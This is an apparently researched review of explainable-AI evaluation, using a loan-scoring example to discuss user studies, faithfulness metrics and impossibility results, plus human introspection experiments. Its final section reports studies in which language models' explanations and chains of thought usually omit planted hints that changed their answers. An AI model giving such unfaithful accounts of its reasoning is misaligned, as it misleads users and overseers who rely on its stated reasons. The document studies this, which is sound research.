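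In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of 12 apartments, and all but one group had a model to help them. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even those who had a model but couldn't see its formula. Phillips and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that a less transparent model can be easier to simulate, but this was true only of the eight-input model, since seeing the formula helped when there were two inputs.

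The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-input formula prices at $1,516,000. This is far too high because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula had the information to work this out, yet they moved less far from the model's price than people with a black box, and so made worse estimates. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved.

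A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, the researchers showed some of the 800 participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less well than those who did not, but with it the two groups did about equally well.

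The researchers suggest that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment's strange layout. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you already have in mind. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula had just written down its inflated price as their guess of what the model would predict. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed lower and then made better estimates of their own. But the problem remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

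Lay users who can predict a system's outputs may still not notice its errors. An applicant or loan officer who can calculate every score might still miss an error in the score of a student who has never borrowed. A note that the student has no credit history could help them more than the weights would.

The finding is limited to one kind of model, one subject and one kind of mistake, and to participants who had to work through a series of apartments. The researchers themselves found the formula's weakness by reading it, and used that weakness to design the misleading apartments. They admit that this would have been much harder with a black box. Seeing how a model works seems to help people who are deliberately looking for errors, even if it doesn't help people who are busy with something else.

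### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also rate their understanding of things like tides and rainbows too highly, and lower the rating once they have to explain how these things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary loan platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and color shading that showed how far, according to SHAP, each feature raised or lowered that risk. They could load other requests or invent their own. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

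| Stage just completed | Average rating, moderated | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test's eight questions, participants chose which of five bands the predicted risk would fall into. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Guessing would give about 1.9 right answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so they had learned something, but far less than their ratings suggested. A rating of 4 meant that participants thought they understood the relative importance of the features.

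The explanations raised the online group's ratings from 4.33 to 4.75. After the participants saw their results, the ratings fell to 3.64, lower than before the explanations. The moderated participants had already become less confident when they tried to write down how the model worked. The online participants had not, perhaps because they put in less effort. They spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, versus 9.8 in the moderated group.

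This is good evidence that people's own ratings are a poor guide to their understanding. Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone's predictions without the explanations, so the results don't show that the explanations were useless. The final ratings may also be inaccurate, since some online participants lowered theirs even after getting five of the eight questions right, which is well above chance.

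The model was also much harder to learn than the loan formula. It was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each case, and the effect of one feature can depend on the others. In the loan formula, a missed payment lowers any borrower's score by 40 points, but in a random forest the effect may differ from one borrower to the next. Participants who thought aloud noticed such exceptions but struggled to decide when to generalize from them. Some made up rules from a few features, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk," and missed the influence of others. The illusion might well be weaker for a simple formula, but this experiment did not include one.

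### Empty explanations

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but contains no new information. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "Our score combines your income, debts and payment history to reach the right decision." The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, which found that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. The trust experiment by Eiband and others, mentioned earlier, used placebic explanations.

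*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared the effects of explanations on satisfaction and on performance. The researchers asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best ages for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practiced on ten scenarios and saw the correct age after each. A third of them saw only the correct age. Another third also got a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest got the correct age and what the researchers call an actionable explanation, for example that this person will live long and should therefore claim later, to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

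In this final test, people who had received actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The difference between actionable explanations and none was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the size of their errors. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that placebic explanations fail than that actionable ones help.

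Participants in both explanation groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This was a crude measure, because it averaged three statements and only one mentioned explanations, while the other two were about enjoying the agent and working with it. Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them, but the researchers could not establish whether these ratings differed between the groups or were equivalent. The helpfulness ratings were somewhat related to learning, since people who made smaller errors tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). A questionnaire can therefore fail to detect an empty explanation, though specific questions may be more informative than general ones.

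The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, and participants were learning more about how to plan a pension than about how an AI system works. The focus on pension planning is less of a problem for the loan example than it might seem, since most refused applicants would be happy to learn what the lender rewards. The study provides less evidence about whether automatically generated explanations can teach people to predict a complex model.

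Better tests of understanding would not necessarily show whether explanations improve the decisions people make with a system. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Zana Buçinca and others, who argue that neither people's ratings nor their ability to predict what the system will do reliably shows this.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7 percent of the total, included some kind of human study.

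The 0.7 percent figure depends heavily on which papers are counted. A keyword search also collects papers that mention explainability only in passing and make no claim about what people understand. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) cite earlier reviews that selected papers more narrowly and found much higher shares. One found user evaluations in a fifth of its papers. Even the review with the highest share, which covered 62 studies, found no user evaluation in 41 percent of them, although 97 percent acknowledged that users need explanations. The true share of explanation methods tested on people is probably well above 0.7 percent.

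Existing tests of whether lay users understand an explanation often measure something else. Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies and found a lack of validated and standardized measures. Many of the studies evaluated a system as a whole and neglected its explanations. A loan website could do well in such a study because its forms are easy to fill in.

Healthcare has similar problems. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82. They excluded 84 that had no user study, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation, 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, and others for reasons such as a person having secretly played the AI. They found that most papers focus on understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers have not agreed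 on how to define these or when each one matters.

The Dagstuhl seminar of spring 2025, which brought together specialists in AI and human-computer interaction, left three challenges open. Researchers need to decide which aspects of an explanation to assess, balancing technical rigor against human needs. They also need to measure those aspects consistently and to adapt both the aspects and the measures to each use. Speith's preliminary review had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, but many overlapped or were the same property under different names. Another speaker, Nava Tintarev, pointed out that few researchers repeat earlier studies, which makes the repeated experiments on apartment prices unusual.

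The participants recommended measuring both what people think they understand and what they actually understand, then comparing the two, because overconfident people may use a system too much and underconfident people may use it too little. They also suggested examining the answers to each question separately, since a total score can hide which parts of a system people have misunderstood. How much people need to understand depends on their goals. Stumpf and colleagues compare a driver, who needs to know how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who needs to know how it works inside. A refused applicant is closer to the driver, and could contest the missed payment without being able to recite the formula.

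The seminar did not settle what an explanation has to be about, either. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. Someone could fully understand such an argument, and even find it correct, while learning little about what produced the output.

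## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and how that is tested

Explanations of the kind Clark described would satisfy NIST's third principle, Explanation Accuracy, only if they also reflected what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They admit that this is an intuition rather than a formal definition, since nobody has settled what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes.

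### Correct, convincing and complete explanations

An explanation can be faithful whether or not the model's decision is correct, so a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against scoring explanations using correct answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect what people think the model should have done.

They also advise against asking people whether an explanation looks right, because that measures plausibility. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. This argument holds for models that nobody can read, but not for the loan formula, which anyone can check. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. The judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the false reasons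 can affect the ruling.

Good results from users also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the system's reasons. The tests of task performance described earlier therefore measure usefulness, which an unfaithful explanation can also have.

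A faithful explanation can be incomplete. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in full to a colleague but only in outline to friends. Leaving things out becomes a problem if a refused applicant mistakes one reason for the only reason. Adrian Weller, quoted in the NIST report, therefore compares faithfulness to the courtroom instruction to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth.

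### Two lenders with the same decisions

Some researchers measure faithfulness by building a simple stand-in for a model and counting how often the two give the same output. This is not enough, because two systems can give the same output for different reasons. Suppose two lenders use the same formula, except that one subtracts 40 points for each missed payment and the other subtracts 40 points for each warning letter in the applicant's file. If each missed payment so far has led to exactly one letter, the two lenders give every applicant the same score.

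The first lender's formula would be a perfect stand-in for the second's by this measure. Yet "the missed payment lowered your score by 40 points" is true only of the first lender. This matters to an applicant whose bank recorded a missed payment by mistake. Correcting the record would get them the loan from the first lender, but the second would refuse them again unless somebody also removed the letter.

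Phillips and colleagues likewise say that an explanation is not accurate just because it copies the system's predictions. They also warn that developers can manipulate explanations to hide a system's bias.

### Three assumptions and the case for degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the ways in which researchers had tested faithfulness, and set them out without vouching for them.

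The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same predictions. The two lenders are a counterexample, at least for their actual applicants, because they make the same decisions and a faithful method should still explain them differently.

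The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if a tiny change to the input alters the explanation but not the output. The assumption is reasonable for the loan formula, where small changes have small effects. It fails for a lender that first refuses anyone with less than 12 months of credit history and then refuses anyone else with a debt ratio above 25. If two nearly identical applicants both have debt ratios of 30, but one has 11 months of history and the other has 12, the lender refuses the first for short credit history and the second for debt.

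The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It holds exactly for the loan formula but not for many complex models, such as the random forest in the study of imaginary loans, where one feature's effect could depend on the others.

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case that violated one. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive. Like Rudin, they argued that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, and called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input. For example, a simple approximation of a complicated credit model might be accurate for applicants with long credit histories but inaccurate for students.

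It makes more sense to rate faithfulness by degree for an explanation method, which has to work for many inputs, than for a single narrow statement. These ratings require a scale, and researchers have proposed many.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same caution to models called "inherently interpretable", a claim they say needs checking. Their example is attention mechanisms, parts of a language model that weight some words more than others. Researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

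### What counts as the process

Suppose a third lender looks up each score in a table that covers every combination of income, debt ratio and missed payments, and every entry matches the first lender's formula. "The missed payment took 40 points off your score" is true of this lender in one sense, because the entry for the same applicant without the missed payment is 40 points higher. But it is false as a description of the calculation, because the lender looks up the score without subtracting anything.

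Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what we mean by the process behind the output. We could mean the model's weights, which leave nothing out but are rarely readable. We could also mean the features the model has learned, which are the internal patterns it responds to. Phillips and colleagues describe a method called TCAV, which is meant to express the state of a neural network in terms of concepts that people recognize, such as colors. Finally, we could mean the factors that would have changed the output if they had been different.

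The third is usually enough for a refused applicant, while a developer who wants to repair a model may need the first or second. NIST's definition covers all of them, because under it an explanation can correctly reflect either the reason for the output or the system's process.

Many tests measure only the third. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyzes eight tests of feature attributions and similar explanations. All eight change the input and compare the model's scores before and after. Such tests can distinguish the first lender from the second if someone changes the missed payments and the letters separately, but they can't distinguish the formula from the table.

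### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are a hard case for any definition of faithfulness because they can be true of a system's behavior without revealing anything about how it works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them for people affected by automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refused someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. By their definition, the explanation must give the output the system would have returned if the stated input had changed and all the others had stayed the same.

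To find one, they keep the model fixed and search for an altered input x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The first term penalizes outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalizes inputs that are far from x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance measure has a large effect on the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes to each student's inputs that would have produced an average prediction. With a simple distance measure, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. When the measure accounted for how much each input normally varies, the search changed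 the exam scores but not the grade averages.

In Wachter and colleagues' example, the counterfactuals for the two black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

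The NIST report says they argue that "explanations do need to meet the explanation accuracy property". A "not" seems to be missing, because the report goes on to say that they consider counterfactuals sufficient, and that counterfactuals need not reveal a system's inner workings.

Wachter and colleagues argue that explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future, and that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic. They therefore reject explanation accuracy if it means describing the system's inner workings, but they do not say that explanations may be inaccurate. In their example, a rejected applicant is told that they would have been offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. If the lender would still have refused them at that income, the statement would be false and would fail the paper's own definition of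 a counterfactual explanation. A true counterfactual arguably meets NIST's explanation accuracy principle, because it correctly reflects a reason for the output.

Wachter and colleagues still see a need for other kinds of scrutiny alongside counterfactuals. They call it important to make systems interpretable, and they expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

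### Deleting the features ranked highest

The most direct test of a feature attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest and see whether the output changes as much as it should. For images, Samek and others gradually deleted the most important pixels and measured how far the score for the original label fell. For the loan score, removing a feature can mean resetting it to the reference applicant's value. Resetting the missed payment raises the score by 40 points, the debt ratio by 30, and the income by 10, so any explanation that ranks income first is wrong.

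The test can also compare whole rankings by resetting the features one after another.

| Features reset so far | Score if the ranking is missed payment, debt, income | Score if the ranking is income, debt, missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 560 |
| First | 600 | 570 |
| First two | 630 | 600 |
| All three | 640 | 640 |

Both rankings end at the same score, but the first reaches it sooner. Its average rise over the three steps is 63 points, compared with 43 for the second.

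The test assumes that the model treats an altered input the same way as the original. The loan formula does, because it applies the same weights to everyone. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs may have had no training images with black squares in them, so its score could fall because the picture is unusual rather than because the hidden pixels mattered. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the results can depend on how researchers alter the features and on which class the model predicted.

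### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and others tried to solve this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They rank the parts of each input by estimated importance, remove the highest-ranked share, retrain the model on the reduced data and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with the same gaps, a fall in accuracy means that the removed parts contained useful information, not that the gaps were unfamiliar. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since the researchers repeated the training five times for each method of estimating importance and each share removed.

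The weakness of this test is that it measures a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose the first lender's records include both missed payments and warning letters. If a developer removes the missed payments and fits a new formula, the new formula can do just as well by using the letters. The test would then make missed payments look unimportant, although the original formula subtracts 40 points for each one. The benchmark paper acknowledges that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed.

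Researchers have since used ROAR widely, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, also have a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. A method could therefore do well by spreading importance over neighboring pixels.

### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also randomized each layer on its own. The equivalent for the loan score would be to replace the weight of −40 with a random number. A refusal letter would fail this test if it still named the missed payment as the main reason, whatever the number.

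A second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95 percent of those labels right. The network can only have memorized them, so if its map looks the same as one from a network trained on the correct labels, the map cannot be explaining any real connection between the images and their labels.

Two of the simpler methods, the gradient method and GradCAM, passed. The gradient method scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output, and GradCAM highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. In both cases, the maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces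 outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as a blank one, to the real image, gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, so a person looking at the map might have noticed little wrong. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original map. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to such methods in effect multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, which leaves the picture itself visible in the map.

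The results gave strong reason not to judge saliency maps by eye, but the conclusions about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomization test's outcome depends on the data. The researchers made pictures that each contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test, highlighting the object that determined the label. When a picture contains only one object, a map of its outline may look the same whether or not the method reflects what the network is doing.

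Passing is also only a minimum requirement. A map can change whenever the weights change and still put the importance in the wrong place.

### Comparing with a known answer

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that applies unit tests to attribution methods, notes that most metrics can only rank methods against one another, because there is usually no true attribution to compare them with. One solution is to create artificial data in which only certain features matter, train a model on it, and measure how much the explanation overlaps with those features.

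This test assumes, as Baer and colleagues describe, that a model with high accuracy must be using the intended features, but such a model may be using others. If the second lender's developers had created data in which missed payments determined who defaulted, their formula could still predict every default from the letters. An explanation that named the letters would then fail the test despite being faithful, and a false one that named missed payments would pass.

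The comparison is safer when we know the model's formula. We can then check whether an attribution method applied to the loan score gives −40, −30 and −10, although the right answers depend on which applicant is used as the reference.

### How far the tests agree

The tests often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a study in which Tomsett and others found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly. A method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another, and some metrics depended strongly on undocumented settings. Baer and colleagues report that deletion tests and comparisons with a known answer can disagree about the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite researchers who concluded that some metrics are too unreliable for real use, and others who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks,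 which process data about connections.

Some of this disagreement is measurement error, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of it arises because a list of important features can mean several things, and different tests check different meanings. They sort the eight tests into three groups. The first group checks whether the attributions predict how much the model's score changes. The second checks whether disturbing the named features changes the score, and the third checks whether those features are enough to keep the score where it was. An explanation that doubled all the loan figures, to 80, 60 and 20, would do perfectly on a deletion test, which uses only the ranking, but badly on a test of size.

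The second and third groups can even rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a lender subtracts a total of 40 points if an applicant has missed a loan payment, a card payment, or both, and another 30 points for high debt. An applicant with all three problems loses 70 points.

| The explanation names | Points regained if only this problem goes away | Points still lost if only this problem remains |
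|---|---|---|
| The missed loan payment | 0 | 40 |
| High debt | 30 | 30 |

The explanation that names debt does better on a test called comprehensiveness, which uses the first column of figures, while the one that names the missed loan payment does better on a test called sufficiency, which uses the second. Both results are right about the lender, because the missed payment was enough to take 40 points off the applicant's score, but clearing it would not have raised the score.

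US lenders face this choice when they write refusal letters. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons they give to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids them to leave out a principal reason. It does not prescribe one method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features and using Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the groups. The lender would then name the groups with the largest shares.

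If the lender treated the two missed payments in the example above separately, each would get 20 points, and debt would come first with 30. If the lender grouped them under "payment history", that group would get 40 and come first. Someone has to justify the grouping on grounds other than the mathematics.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the test to suit the explanation's purpose. One purpose of the US rule is to teach applicants how to improve their applications. Comprehensiveness suits that purpose, since it would stop the lender from telling this applicant to clear a single missed payment when that wouldn't help. Another purpose is to discourage discrimination, for which comprehensiveness could mislead. If two inputs both stood in for race and either was enough to lower the score, removing them one at a time would make each look harmless.

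*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Sun (2026) also concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single metric is enough for all tasks. Reporting several metrics makes it harder to hide an unfavorable result, but an auditor who must approve or reject a lender's letters still needs a reason to give one result more weight than another.

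### What feature attributions cannot show

Some uses of feature attributions fail for mathematical reasons, so better metrics would not remove every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, as in the loan example. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

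Two scoring formulas can differ and still produce the same attribution. In the loan formula, an income of 45 earns 90 points and an income of 50 earns 100, so the attribution for income is −10. If another lender also gave 90 points for 45 and 100 for 50, but only 85 for 47, the attribution would still be −10, because it depends only on the points given at 45 and 50.

| Income | Points from the loan formula | Points from the other lender |
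|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90 | 90 |
| 47 | 94 | 85 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 |

An applicant whose income rises from 45 to 47 would gain 4 points from the first lender and lose 5 from the second. The applicant cannot tell from the attribution which lender they are dealing with.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any complete and linear method if the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is with ordinary neural networks. For any attribution and any behavior near the applicant's own values, some model produces that attribution and behaves that way. Someone who uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance. If their rule is right at least 80 percent of the time for models whose score falls with income, it will be right at most 20 percent of the time for some models whose score rises. Guessing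 "falls" at random 80 percent of the time would do as well.

This result describes the worst case, and real models might behave better, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

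The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the loan score, for which all these methods give the right answer. The attribution of −10 is also still true, since an income of 45 lowered the applicant's score by 10 points with either lender, compared with an income of 50. But the applicant cannot infer from that comparison what a small raise would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a raise would help, the lender can enter incomes of 46, 47 and 48 and compare the scores. This takes a lot of computation when there are many features. They estimate that about 20,000 runs to test whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels would detect more than 90 percent of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply.

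*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which includes a computer-checked proof, shows a different limit that applies when features are strongly correlated. No ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete now means that it orders every pair. Suppose a lender's records contain both missed payments and warning letters, and a developer trains the scoring model twice. The first model might rely mostly on the missed payments and the second mostly on the letters, with equally good results. A ranking has to change between the two models to be faithful to both, so one that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. The only alternative is to leave the two features unranked.

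For a refused applicant, stability is the easiest of the three to give up, because they need to know about the model used to refuse them. But without stability, the lender may have to give a different main reason after each retraining, even to applicants whose records and scores have not changed.

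## Whether people and language models explain themselves faithfully

The lender in the worked example could have a loan officer or a language model make its decisions and write a letter of reasons with each refusal. The reasons would then come from the decision-maker, whereas methods such as SHAP probe a system from outside. This is an advantage only if the officer or the model can identify what led to the decision.

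### How well people explain their own decisions

The NIST report reviews how well people meet its four principles. Phillips and colleagues consider only people's explanations of their own judgments, not of outside events, and call these explanations "largely unreliable". They argue that a human baseline is useful whether people want machines to match humans or do much better. They also report that giving reasons can make decisions worse. Experts' skills become automatic and hard to put into words, and people detect lies better when they don't have to judge explicitly whether someone is lying.

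Some of the best-known evidence on whether people explain themselves faithfully comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

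In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this one doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, here the brand Tide, from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

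Nisbett and Wilson also describe a puzzle that the psychologist Maier set in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some of them had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. They all credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

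Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by judging which causes would be plausible, using common beliefs about why people do things, rather than by looking back at what happened in their minds. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs should come up with the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a job applicant's file, which in some versions mentioned that she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her and estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence their own ratings. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations from .77 for ratings of her flexibility to .99 for intelligence. The participants' reports were most accurate for intelligence, where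 common beliefs about what influences such ratings happen to be right.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The word pairs may have been one cause among several, so "my mother uses it" could also have been true. Critics have since challenged the statistics in the job applicant study, and a reanalysis found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stocking experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper could be right that the chosen pair seemed sheerer without knowing that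 its position had made it seem so.

Later experiments tested whether people remember what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times per person they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps immediately, and at most 26 percent counting later reports. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons equally confident, detailed and emotional in both cases. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blond woman.

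The effect, known as choice blindness, extends to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in a park rate moral statements in a survey, then secretly reversed two of the statements. When the participants read out and explained their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

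But people may notice more than they let on. In a computer version of the experiment, reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs and were each shown the one they hadn't chosen eight times. They reported 56 percent of the swaps at once. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, the total rose to 92 percent, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Of the ten participants who never reported a swap during the experiment, nine said they had assumed the swaps were part of it. The rates don't carry over directly to the original study, which used a convincing conjuring trick and fewer swaps, but a smaller second experiment with faces also found that people didn't mention swaps they had noticed.

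This is a different explanation for the false reasons, but they are still false. Eight of the ten silent participants admitted that they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They knew which pictures they had picked, but a listener would have been just as misled as if they hadn't known.

The human baseline for faithful explanation is therefore low, though perhaps not as low as NIST's summary suggests. It is also a weak excuse for unfaithful explanations from a language model, because a model's stated reasons are easier to test. A lender can run a model on the same loan application many times, changing one figure each time, and check whether the decisions fit the reasons given. The lender can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the original application.

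### Planted hints

Nisbett and Wilson introduced an influence without drawing attention to it, then checked whether people reported it. Researchers have since done the same with language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and others gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with a misleading cue. The cue was sometimes a set of solved examples in which the right answer was always (A), and sometimes a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cue and often gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

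Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints to the questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

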